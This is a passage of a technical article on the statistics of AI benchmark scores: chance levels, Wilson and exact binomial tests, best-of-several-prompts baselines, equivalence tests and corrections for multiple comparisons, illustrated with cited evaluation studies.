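Four-option questions are better than two-option questions at detecting a little knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability c of guessing each one correctly. Its expected score is then c + s(1 − c). On 200 questions, this score reaches the 95% threshold when s is 14% with two options, but only 8% with four.

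The Wald interval gives a different and less reliable rule. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a test based on the central limit theorem has the same weaknesses as the matching interval. For 8 right answers out of 10 on a true-or-false quiz, the 95% Wald interval runs from 55.2% to 104.8% and excludes 50%, while the Wilson interval runs from 49.0% to 94.3% and includes it. A guesser would land at least that far from 5 right answers, in either direction, 10.9% of the time, so the Wilson result is the sensible one.

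### A hard case: 114 right out of 200

A score of 114 out of 200 is 57%, just above the 95% threshold of 56.9%. The Wilson interval runs from 50.07% to 63.7%, and the matching score test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.048, which is significant at the usual 5% level.

The exact binomial test, however, gives a p-value of about 0.056, which is not significant at the 5% level. It adds up the actual probabilities of every result at least as far from 100 as this one (114 or more right answers, or 86 or fewer). The Clopper-Pearson interval, which inverts an exact test, therefore includes 50%.

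The tests differ because the number of right answers is a whole number and Wilson's bell curve is continuous. In a bar chart of the possible results, the bar for 114 extends from 113.5 to 114.5. The score test measures the area beyond 114, so it leaves out half of that bar. With a continuity correction, which starts the area at 113.5, it would also give 0.056.

The exact figure is the true probability that a guesser produces such a result. A rule that accepts 114 therefore has a false positive rate of 5.6% instead of 5%. No whole number of right answers gives exactly 5%, so the exact test requires 115, which lowers the rate to 4.0%.

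The same disagreement occurs at all four test sizes in the table when chance is 50% and the confidence level is 95%. The exact p-values for 60 of 100, 114 of 200, 167 of 300 and 272 of 500 are all between 0.054 and 0.057, and one more right answer would make each score significant. At 99% with 200 questions the two methods agree, since a score of 119 has an exact p-value of 0.009.

The SciPy code that Bowyer and colleagues recommend uses the function binomtest to compute the Wilson interval, and the same result includes an exact p-value. The two can disagree about whether a score differs from guessing. For 114 correct answers out of 200, the interval excludes 50%, but the p-value is above 0.05. The function also uses a chance level of 50% unless the user enters another, so its default p-value is meaningless for four-option questions.

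If the model gets 114 answers right, an evaluator who chose a method beforehand can follow it. Choosing the method after seeing the score amounts to choosing the conclusion. Either way, a result that one answer could reverse is weak evidence, and readers can see this if the evaluator reports the number of right answers.

### One-sided tests and scores below chance

All the thresholds in the table come from two-sided tests, which split the 5% false-positive rate equally between high and low scores. A one-sided test puts the whole 5% at the top, which lowers the critical z from 1.96 to 1.645, so a high score doesn't need to be as far above guessing to be significant.

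The exact one-sided threshold is the smallest number k for which a guesser has at most a 5% chance of getting k or more right. *A high-precision synchronization and centroid-based framework for single-trial decoding*, a study that classifies brain recordings of people listening to speech, uses this definition. With three equally common classes, the threshold is 115 correct out of 300 trials (38.3%), or 61 out of 150 (40.7%) for a participant who left halfway through. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a language test for two varieties spoken in Cameroon, has three possible answers and 114 predictions per run. The threshold for one run is 47 correct, which gives a p-value of 0.047, while 46 correct gives 0.070.

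*Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* calculates that accuracy on 200 two-option trials must exceed 56% for one-sided significance at 0.05, 58% at 0.01 and 61% at 0.001. Those thresholds require at least 113, 117 and 123 correct answers, while an exact two-sided test requires 115, 119 and 124. A score of 114 would therefore be significant at 0.05 in the one-sided test but not in the two-sided test.

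A one-sided test is reasonable if the evaluator decides in advance that a very low score will count as no different from guessing. Choosing which side to test after seeing the score doubles the false positive rate.

Very low scores often deserve attention. With 200 two-option questions, 86 or fewer right answers is significantly below chance at the 95% level. A model that was guessing would get about half right, so a score this low suggests that its answers are negatively correlated with the answer key. The labels in the key may be reversed, the model may have misread which option the question asks for, or the questions may contain a cue that points to the wrong answer.

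Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Formality was a deliberately misleading cue, because the youngest writer's answer was the most formal. DeepSeek V4 got 23% of its matches right, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. It attributed the teenager's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions, apparently because it treated formality as a sign of age.

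Lee still describes the below-chance result as suggestive, not established. Each session required a one-to-one matching, so its three answers were not independent, and a model could get none, one or all three right, but never two. Testing the session totals gave a p-value of 0.045, whereas treating all 126 matches as independent would have given 0.014.

### What counts as guessing

The chance level depends on how the imagined guesser chooses. A guesser who picks among m options with equal probability has an expected score of 1/m, even if the correct answer is usually "yes" or usually "A", because the guesser has a 1/m probability of picking the correct answer to each question. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) gives a short proof.

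A program that always gives the same answer can also pass the threshold for guessing. If "yes" is correct for 116 of 200 questions, a program that always prints "yes" scores 58%, which is above the 95% threshold for a 50% chance level. To show that a model does better than this program, an evaluator can use 58% as c. The model then needs 130 right answers, or 65%.

*ViSTA* (2026), a study of models that interpret hospital patients' data over time, reports such a baseline for four-option questions. For each category of question, the baseline uses no patient data and answers 200 test questions with the letter that was most often correct in the training data. It scores between 21.0% and 30.5%, depending on the category, while uniform guessing has an expected score of 25%. The highest score is 61 right answers, two short of the 95% threshold.

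Most models that favour an answer don't give it every time. For those, *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), which tests models on recognising emotion in speech, calculates the expected score of a guesser that gives each answer as often as the model does. If the model gives answer i with frequency pᵢ and answer i is correct with frequency qᵢ, the expected score is the sum of pᵢqᵢ over all the answers. A model that says "yes" 80% of the time, on a test where "yes" is right 58% of the time, would score 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.42, or 54.8%, if its answers were unrelated to the questions.

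Models can also favour a position in the list of options, whatever the option there says. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) notes in its study of legal questions that such a model will score above chance if the correct answer is in that position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by placing the correct answer at A for every question in a large test, then at B, C and D. The score of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, changed by as much as 56.9 percentage points when it was given five worked examples and had to answer directly. GPT-5.2's score changed by 2.2 to 8.1 points in English, depending on the prompt, and by up to 20.8 points in Chinese. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no preference.

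When the correct answer appears equally often in each position, a preference for one position doesn't raise a guesser's expected score. The model may still have that preference, and a near-chance score can hide it. In *FriendBench* by Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026), models judged from short clips whether two people already knew each other, as half of the 96 pairs did. One audio model answered "familiar" for every pair and scored exactly 50%. Counting how often a model gives each answer reveals this kind of preference. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law-school admission test, applies a chi-squared test to the letters that models choose.

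Some formats have no single obvious chance level. In the malware part of *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a cybersecurity benchmark, each question has nine options and any number of them may be correct. A guesser who randomly picks how many options to select, and then which ones, gets about 0.63% of questions completely right. A guesser who always selects one option gets 4.3%, because 39% of questions have just one correct option. A score of 3% would be well above the first chance level but below the second, so an evaluator has to say which guesser the comparison uses.

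#### Beating chance without the question

A score far above 1/m rules out uniform guessing, but the model may still lack the ability the test is meant to measure. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a small model on the answer options without the questions and found that it could exploit shortcuts in popular benchmarks. In CamSpokenNLI, a model must decide how two sentences are related. A system that saw only the second sentence still beat chance in all three runs for one language, with 60, 49 and 52 correct out of 114.

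Scoring above chance from the answer options alone isn't always a flaw. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the options and found that some inferred the missing question and then solved it. That takes real knowledge, even if the test wasn't meant to be solved that way.

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a control that pairs each question with the options of another question and scores the model as usual. A model that relies on the question should fall to chance, whereas one that recognises correct-looking options will stay above it.

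#### Answers that don't count

Models sometimes refuse to answer or reply in a form that the marking program cannot read. Counting these replies as wrong can make a model that is guessing appear to do worse than guessing. One audio model in FriendBench answered 43 of the 96 questions and got 21 right, which is 48.8% of those it answered. Counting the other 53 as wrong would lower its score to 21.9%, far below the lower 95% threshold for guessing of 40.0%.

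Girard and colleagues leave refusals out of the accuracy figure and report the share of answered questions beside it. They describe the behaviour of this model and two similar ones as "declining-plus-guessing". Leaving out refusals avoids a false finding of below-chance performance, but a model that refuses hard questions and answers easy ones will have a higher accuracy than one that attempts everything, so readers need both figures.

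#### Chance-adjusted scores

A score of 60% means more on a test with four options than on one with two. A chance-adjusted score puts them on the same scale, with 0 for the expected result of guessing and 1 for a perfect score:

adjusted score = (p̂ − c)/(1 − c)

Adjusting for guessing turns a raw score of 60% into 20% with two options and 46.7% with four. The same adjustment applies to both ends of a Wilson interval, so the adjusted interval excludes zero exactly when the original excludes c, the score expected from guessing. Adjustment makes scores easier to compare but adds no evidence that they differ from guessing.

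*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, has questions with different numbers of options, so it applies the formula to each question and averages the results. A right answer always counts as 1, while a wrong answer counts as −1 with two options and −1/3 with four. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of Australian clinical rules, uses the same formula for answers with several parts. It multiplies the chances of guessing each part, so two yes-or-no parts give a chance level of 25%. It treats numbers and free text as impossible to guess. The adjustment lowers Llama 4 Maverick's score from 51.5% to 45.6%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 92.0% to 91.2%.

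On a mixed test with 100 two-option and 100 four-option questions, the chance level for the raw score is the average, 37.5%. The variance of a guesser's score is the sum of c(1 − c) over the questions, divided by n², where c is the chance of guessing a question correctly and n is the number of questions. This gives a 95% threshold of 44.0%. Putting 37.5% into the ordinary formula gives 44.2%, which is slightly too strict, but the difference rarely matters.

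### The best of several prompts

Evaluators often try several wordings of the instructions, or several sets of worked examples, and report the highest score. The ordinary significance threshold is then too low, because each additional attempt gives a model that is only guessing another chance to exceed it by luck.

Yauney and Mimno propose comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t guessers. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets k or fewer answers right. The probability that all t guessers get k or fewer right is F(k)ᵗ, so the best of them gets exactly k with probability F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ. The average of the best score is their maximum random baseline:

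maximum random baseline = (1/n) × Σ k[F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ], summed over k from 0 to n

When a model is tested with several prompts and only its best score is reported, the baseline for guessing is the highest accuracy expected from the same number of random guessers. With one prompt, this baseline is the ordinary chance level. With ten prompts and 100 two-option questions, it is about 57.5%. With 1,000 such questions, it takes more than 10,000 prompts to raise the baseline to 57.5%.

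In their main experiment, Yauney and Mimno tested six small models, compressed to make the tasks harder, on 16 tasks with at most 200 questions each. They tried up to 200 sets of worked examples for each combination of model, task and number of examples. The best score beat ordinary chance in 255 of the 288 combinations, but it beat the maximum random baseline, which is the average best score among the same number of random guessers, in only 199. So 22% of the scores that beat chance did not beat this stricter baseline.

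The problem was smaller in published results with stronger models or fewer prompts. Yauney and Mimno re-examined one set of experiments with ten prompts each and found that 3.3% of above-chance results fell below the stricter baseline. In another set, with 320 prompt formats and 1,000 questions per task, 9.8% of above-chance results fell below it.

The baseline is an average, so many sets of guessers will beat it. For a significance test, Yauney and Mimno give the probability that the best of t guessers gets at least k right:

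p = 1 − F(k − 1)ᵗ

Suppose the best of ten prompts gets 116 out of 200 two-option questions right. A single guesser does at least that well 1.4% of the time, but the best of ten guessers does so 13% of the time. The best prompt needs 119 right answers before the chance of the best of ten guessers doing as well falls below 5%.

The calculation treats the ten attempts as independent. Similar prompts usually lead a model to many of the same answers, so trying ten of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than ten independent attempts would be, and the correction can be too severe. Yauney and Mimno leave a full test for dependent prompts to future work. If there are enough questions, a simpler solution is to choose the prompt on one set and test it once on another, for which the ordinary chance level is correct.

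They also checked whether the stricter baseline helps predict success on such a second set. Prompts that beat it were more likely to beat chance again than prompts that beat only the ordinary level. However, the stricter baseline also rejected some good prompts, and its predictions were right 79% of the time overall, compared with 82% for the ordinary level, which predicted success in nearly every case.

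### Why a score near chance doesn't prove guessing

A model with a true accuracy of 55% does better than guessing, but a test of 200 two-option questions will usually fail to distinguish it from a guesser. The model will get 110 right on average, and the 95% threshold is 114. It reaches that threshold about 31% of the time, and the 99% threshold about 11% of the time.

The table shows the power of a 200-question test against a chance level of 50%, calculated from the binomial distribution.

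| True accuracy | Passes at 95% | Passes at 99% | Passes at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 9% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 55% | 31% | 11% | 3% |
| 60% | 83% | 59% | 31% |
| 65% | 99% | 95% | 83% |

The test is good at detecting a true accuracy of 65% and poor at detecting 55%. To detect 55% with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 780 questions at 95% confidence or 1,170 at 99%.

Even a true accuracy of exactly 50% wouldn't prove that a model guesses. Lee found that GPT-4o's average on the age-matching task, 25%, was not significantly different from chance (p = 0.12). But the model got all three matches wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with about 14 expected from random matching, and the pattern of its session scores did differ from chance (p = 0.003). Grok 4.5 scored 35%, and neither its average nor its pattern of session scores differed significantly from chance. However, it attributed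 the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old in 22 of 42 sessions. Lee describes its performance on this task as equivalent to guessing but doesn't conclude that it guessed at random.

### Upper limits and equivalence tests

The upper end of the interval shows how accurate a model with a near-chance score could plausibly be. If a model gets 104 of 200 two-option questions right, the 95% Wilson interval is 45.1% to 58.8%. The model may be guessing, or it may have a true accuracy of 58%. An evaluator who only needs to rule out high accuracy can use a one-sided 95% limit, which is the upper end of the 90% interval, and report that the accuracy is at most 57.7%.

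An evaluator needs an equivalence test to conclude that a model is practically no better or worse than a guesser. The standard method is TOST (two one-sided tests), which Singh (2026) explains in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* as a way to show that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. The evaluator first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is then that the difference is at least m, not that it is zero, so failing to detect a difference on a small test no longer counts as showing equivalence.

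With a margin of five points around a 50% guessing rate, the method tests whether the true accuracy could be 45% or lower and, separately, whether it could be 55% or higher. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the accuracy is within five points of chance. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between 45% and 55%.

A test of 200 questions can never meet that requirement, because even a score of exactly 50% has a 90% Wilson interval of 44.2% to 55.8%. With a margin of ten points, the evaluator can declare the model equivalent to guessing if it gets between 92 and 108 answers right. A model that guesses at random scores in that range 77% of the time.

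For a guesser on two-option questions to pass with 80% probability, the approximate number of questions is

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.5/m)²

An equivalence test needs about 860 questions for a five-point margin and about 5,350 for a two-point margin. Singh's version of the formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282. That value would suit a test with one boundary, but an equivalence test can fail at either end. When the true difference is zero, using 0.842 therefore gives a power of 60%, not the 80% that Singh states.

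The margin is a judgement about how large a difference matters, so researchers should set it before they see the results. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* uses a margin of two percentage points to test whether shuffling the answer options leaves accuracy unchanged. In Singh's audit of 16 claims that compressed models were equivalent to their originals, none came with a numerical margin declared in advance.

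An evaluator can also allow for an undecided result. Epstein compares the leading model's Wilson interval with a pass mark of 95%. The model fails if the whole interval is below the mark and passes if the whole interval is above it. If the interval contains the mark, the evaluator needs to ask more questions. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of 137 right, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result was undecided. Epstein had raised the mark from 90% after seeing earlier results, which is normally a serious weakness, but here the result would have been undecided at either mark. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, about 350 questions in total would be enough to show that it is below 95%.

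## Why some papers use 99% or wider confidence levels

At the 95% level, a test on a model that is guessing gives a false positive about one time in twenty, and evaluators rarely run only one test. If 30 models guess on four tasks each and an analyst compares all 120 scores with chance, about six scores will look significant at 95%, 1.2 at 99% and 0.12 at 99.9%. Roughly half of the false positives will be above chance, and a reader who sees only those will think that a few models have learned something.

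### How false positives add up

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests. If m independent tests each have a false positive rate of α, the probability of no false positives is (1 − α)ᵐ, so the family-wise error rate is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

| Independent tests | 95% level | 99% level | 99.9% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 26% | 6% | 0.6% |
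| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 120 | 99.8% | 70% | 11% |

Tests within one evaluation are seldom independent. Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests that reuse the same four scores, so one score that is too high or too low by chance can produce several false positives at once. The average number of false positives is still 0.3 per evaluation, but they are concentrated in fewer evaluations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found a family-wise error rate of about 19% in a simulation of this case, compared with 26% for independent tests.

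The number of tests can also affect how to interpret a significant result. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) gave four models personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant type and compared their scores in 18 subjects, which took 720 tests. Five differences were significant, and two remained significant after correction. If every test had a false positive rate of exactly 5%, chance alone would have produced about 36 significant differences. The actual count was probably lower because the test used only the questions on which two personas' results differed, and such tests rarely give a significant result when there are few of these questions.

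### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With five tests and a limit of 5%, a p-value must be 0.01 or less to count as significant. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the limit holds whether or not the tests are independent. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the correction to detect whether a provider has modified a model. It compares many features of the model's old and new text and reports a change if any feature's p-value meets the reduced threshold.

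Holm's method also limits the probability of any false positive to 5%, and it finds every significant result that Bonferroni's method finds. With five models, the analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. To see why the limit holds, suppose m₀ of the models are guessing. When the first of these is tested, at least m₀ tests remain, so its threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ guessing models has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

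The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the results declared significant. For five p-values and a limit of 5%, the analyst compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/5, finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and declares it and all smaller ones significant.

The table shows all three methods applied to five models that each answered 200 two-option questions. The p-values come from the score test that the Wilson interval is based on. The last three columns contain adjusted p-values, which the analyst can compare directly with 0.05.

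| Right answers | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 118 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| 116 | 0.024 | 0.118 | 0.071 | 0.039 |
| 114 | 0.048 | 0.239 | 0.095 | 0.060 |
| 107 | 0.322 | 1 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Four models beat chance without a correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. A fixed 99% level also leaves one, and a 99.9% level leaves none. (Exact binomial p-values are slightly larger. For 118 right answers the exact figure is 0.013, which misses Holm's second threshold of 0.0125.)

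Benjamini-Hochberg suits a long list of leads for further study, where a few false ones do little harm. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version holds under any dependence but is stricter, because it divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) applies it to a main set of 369 tests, for which the divisor is about 6.5.

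### A fixed level or a correction

A fixed 99% level is equivalent to a Bonferroni correction for five tests, and a 99.9% level to one for 50. For the 120 tests at the start of this section, Bonferroni requires a p-value of about 0.0004 or less. On 200 two-option questions, a model then needs at least 125 right answers, one more than at the 99.9% level.

Some papers test at a very strict level without reporting wider intervals. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) reports 95% Wilson intervals but compares pairs of languages at a threshold of 0.0018. This threshold is 0.05 divided by 28, the number of pairs among eight languages, and corresponds to a confidence level of 99.8%. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) likewise corrects 15 comparisons by Holm's method but leaves its 95% intervals unadjusted. Checking whether an unadjusted interval contains zero can give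 a different result from the corrected test.

Corrections also depend on which tests the analyst counts together. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, ranks nine models on MMLU, a broad test with 14,042 questions. It highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking but corrects for all 36 pairs it computed, because unreported comparisons count too. After this correction, three of the eight gaps are not significant, including one of 1.3 percentage points with a corrected p-value of 0.065. If the two scores were independent, the uncorrected p-value for that gap would be 0.03 or less.

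Other papers correct for fewer tests at a time. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of whether models notice that they are being tested, corrects for 24 tests on harmful prompts and, separately, for 24 on benign prompts. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) applies Benjamini-Hochberg across ten datasets separately for each model, so adding another model doesn't make the threshold stricter. Both choices are defensible, but correcting in smaller groups leaves more false positives in the paper as a whole.

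A fixed 99% level avoids having to decide which tests to count. Under Bonferroni, 118 right answers out of 200 is significant in a paper that tests four models but not in one that tests five. With a fixed level, a score's significance doesn't depend on how many models the paper tests, and readers can correct for the number of tests themselves. But the family-wise error rate then grows with the number of tests.

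Epstein treats two models as different if their 95% Wilson intervals don't overlap, a rule set before the first run. This is stricter than testing the difference at the 5% level. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the gap must exceed 3.92 standard errors of a single score, or 2.77 standard errors of the difference, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. Among 378 pairs of equally good models, about two would still appear different. Epstein also checked the pairs with a separate test and Holm's correction.

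### Small evaluations with shared questions

Bonferroni allows for the worst possible dependence between tests, so it can be stricter than necessary when comparisons overlap. Arawjo simulated evaluations in which 3 to 20 models answered the same 15 to 1,000 questions. The table shows how often each correction gave at least one false positive when the models were equally good (the target was 5%), and how often it separated the best model from all the others when the models differed.

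| Correction | False positives, right-or-wrong marks | False positives, continuous marks | Best model separated, right-or-wrong marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 3.1% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 3.1% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 3.1% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 3.5% | 26.0% |

Bonferroni and Holm were stricter than intended, especially on small tests. With 15 right-or-wrong questions, their family-wise error rate was 0.2%. The corrections caused only part of this, because the underlying test for right-or-wrong marks had a false positive rate of just 1.9% when Arawjo used it for a single comparison. For continuous marks, the false positive rate for a single comparison was close to 5%, so the shortfall there comes mainly from the correction.

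Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by counting only the remaining hypotheses that can all be true at once. Suppose an analyst comparing models A, B and C has already concluded that A differs from B. Then C cannot equal both of them, so at most one of the two remaining pairs can be a true tie. Holm's procedure would compare the next p-value with 0.05/2, while Shaffer's compares it with 0.05.

The Romano-Wolf procedure estimates the dependence between comparisons from the data instead of assuming the worst case. It resamples whole questions, keeping every model's marks on a question together, and records the largest difference that chance produces across all comparisons in each resample. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the first threshold. The procedure then removes the comparisons that exceed this threshold and repeats the calculation for the rest.

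Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for tests with 30 or more questions, and Shaffer for smaller tests or whenever any model has fewer than five right or five wrong answers. On ten-question samples from real benchmarks, Romano-Wolf's family-wise error rate was 7.8%. Benjamini-Hochberg found the best model most often, but it doesn't limit the family-wise error rate when some models really differ. Romano-Wolf's gain over Bonferroni was under two percentage points, so an evaluator who has already used Bonferroni has lost little.

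For intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which gives each of m intervals a confidence level of 0.95^(1/m) so that all m should simultaneously contain their true values 95% of the time. With ten comparisons, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.5%. When answers were marked right or wrong, the corrected intervals simultaneously contained all the true differences about 98% of the time.

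Choosing a winner is also a multiple comparison, because the highest of many scores partly reflects luck. *The Leaderboard Lottery* simulated leaderboards calibrated to real data and varied the prompts. The reported winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Separate 95% intervals for each model don't account for the selection of the top score, so the paper computes a set of plausible winners that contains the best model at least 95% of the time.

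### Unreported choices and unlikely claims

A correction for multiple testing can't account for tests that nobody reports. An evaluator who tries five prompts, two scoring rules and two ways of extracting the answer has 20 possible results to choose from, and may report only the best. A stricter confidence level, such as 99%, gives readers some protection when they don't know how many results the evaluator looked at.

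*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites a 2014 paper by Søgaard and colleagues, who found conventional thresholds too permissive in language research. They estimated that, even with unbiased data and perfect metrics, the field needed a p-value threshold of about 0.0025 (a 99.75% confidence level) to keep the real risk of a false positive below 5%.

Some claims also need a stricter test because they are unlikely to be true in the first place. Suppose researchers test 110 prompting tricks at the 95% level with 80% power, and only ten of the tricks work. On average, they will detect eight of the ten, but five of the 100 useless tricks will also pass, so five of the 13 apparent successes (38%) will be false.

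Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2018) made this argument for science in general in *Redefine statistical significance*. They proposed a threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and suggested calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". With the same number of questions, that threshold would reduce the share of significant results that are false in the prompting example to about 9%. But power would fall to 50%, so the test would miss half of the tricks that work. Restoring 80% power would take about 70% more questions.

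Lakens and colleagues (2018) replied in *Justify your alpha* that no single threshold suits every study, and that researchers should choose a level in advance and defend it, considering the consequences of both false positives and false negatives. They also worried that larger studies would leave less money for replication. This objection applies strongly to benchmarks written by experts, but only weakly to puzzles that a program can generate by the thousand, because extra trials then require only computing time. There is little reason to accept weak evidence from a benchmark of that kind.

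### The cost in trials

A stricter level needs more trials to detect the same effect. To detect a true accuracy p against a chance level c, the number of trials is approximately

n = [(z√(c(1 − c)) + 0.842√(p(1 − p)))/(p − c)]²

where 0.842 is the value for 80% power. The first term in the bracket sets the threshold, and the second puts the true accuracy far enough above it that the model passes 80% of the time.

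| Level | 55% against 50% | 60% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 780 trials | 194 trials |
| 99% | 1,170 trials | 289 trials |
| 99.9% | 1,700 trials | 423 trials |
| Bonferroni for 120 tests | 1,910 trials | 474 trials |

Moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more trials, and moving from 95% to 99.9% more than doubles the number. Beyond that, the number rises slowly. A Bonferroni correction for 1,200 tests would need about 2,440 trials to detect 55%, only 28% more than a correction for 120 tests.

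With the same number of trials, a stricter confidence level also exaggerates the effects that pass. On 200 two-option questions, a model with a true accuracy of 55% passes at the 99.9% level only if it scores at least 62%, which overstates its accuracy by seven points or more.

### When a missed effect is worse than a false alarm

Overestimating or underestimating a model's skill at chess problems does little harm. Errors matter more in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with hacking or weapons. A false alarm may delay a release or lead to unnecessary safeguards, while a missed capability may lead to the release of a dangerous model to the public.

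When an evaluator tests whether a model does better than guessing, a strict confidence level makes the test more likely to miss a real ability, which is the dangerous error in this case. At 99.9%, a test of 200 two-option questions almost always fails to distinguish a true accuracy of 55% from guessing. A 90% level or a one-sided test would work better for this purpose.

The advice reverses if the evaluator has to show that the model is safe. Suppose a success rate of 25% on a set of hacking tasks would be dangerous, and the whole Wilson interval must lie below 25% for a model to pass. A model that completes 6 of 50 tasks has a 95% interval of 5.6% to 23.8%, so it passes. Its 99% interval is 4.5% to 28.4%, so it fails and the evaluator has to run more tasks. Under this rule, a wider interval is the cautious choice, and a model can't pass just because the test was too small to detect a dangerous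 success rate.

### Papers that use 90%, and displays that use several levels

Researchers often choose a confidence level by custom. *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019), a study of English noun compounds, uses 95%, which it describes as typical, and lists 90%, 99% and 99.9% as other common levels.

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, chose 90% Wilson intervals and gave no reason. Their benchmark generates logic puzzles in which facts about several people change from one statement to the next. For each of 22 models, they plotted accuracy at five levels of difficulty, four puzzle lengths and seven proportions of relevant statements, for a total of 352 points. About 35 of the 90% intervals should miss the true accuracy, compared with 18 at 95% and three or four at 99%.

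The choice of confidence level makes little visible difference for most of the models. At each level of difficulty, 13 models attempted 2,800 puzzles each, so their intervals extend at most 1.6 points either side at 90% confidence and 2.4 points at 99%. The other nine attempted about 280 each, so their intervals extend up to 4.9 points at 90% and 7.6 points at 99%.

Kaiser and colleagues also report that accuracy often falls and then recovers as the proportion of relevant statements rises. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97% to 89% and then rose to 91%, with about 200 puzzles at each point. That rise is smaller than one standard error, so the error bars alone can't establish it. A regression on all the puzzles provides stronger evidence, because its term for this U-shape is significant at the 99.9% level for GPT-5. The effects of difficulty and length are significant at that level for every model.

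Equivalence tests at the 5% level are a good reason to use 90% intervals. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of the model Gemma 4, uses 95% intervals to establish the direction of a bias and 90% intervals to check whether the bias is within a margin small enough to ignore. The bias did not pass this check in any of the ten conditions, and in eight of them the whole 90% interval lay beyond the margin.

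An evaluator can also show several levels at once. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* proposes a chart that draws the 95% interval in solid colour, then fades through the 99% and 99.9% limits, to stop readers from treating every value inside an error bar as possible and every value outside it as impossible. The fading doesn't correct for multiple tests.

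### What a wider interval cannot repair

Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes a Wald interval 1.68 times as wide, and widens a Wilson interval on a large test by about the same factor. Dependence between trials can require a much larger increase. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested models repeatedly in strategic games, where trials in the same condition shared a prompt, a history and a game. Accounting for this dependence made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals, and the interval for all models together 7.6 times as wide. If the true standard error is 4.1 times the assumed one, a nominal 99.9% interval contains the true value only about 58% of the time.

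A wider confidence level doesn't remove bias from the questions either. Suppose wording cues let a model with no relevant knowledge score 55% on average on a two-option test. Its chance of scoring significantly above guessing at the 99.9% level is 3% with 200 questions and 88% with 2,000, because the larger sample measures the effect of the cues more precisely.

Very large tests can also make negligible effects significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether models could detect interventions in their own internal computation. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the 95% interval for their sensitivity excluded zero. Yet the models would have told a real intervention from a sham one only about 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judging by its width, a 99% interval would also have excluded zero. The paper doesn't count the result as above chance, because the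 effect is too small to be useful for detection.

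## What a few hundred questions can say about the difference between two models

Suppose two models each answer 200 two-option questions. Model A gets 116 right (58%), which is above the 95% threshold for guessing, and model B gets 110 right (55%), which is below it. This doesn't show that A is better, because equally good models often differ by three percentage points on tests of this size. The p-value for the difference is about 0.54.

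Showing that two models differ is harder than showing that one differs from guessing, because the expected score from guessing is known exactly. A score of 58% on 200 questions differs from a chance level of 50% with a p-value of 0.024. If a second model scores 50% on a separate set of 200 questions, the gap is still eight points, but the p-value rises to 0.11 because the second score also varies by chance. The second model would have to score 48% or less to be significantly worse than the first.

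### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

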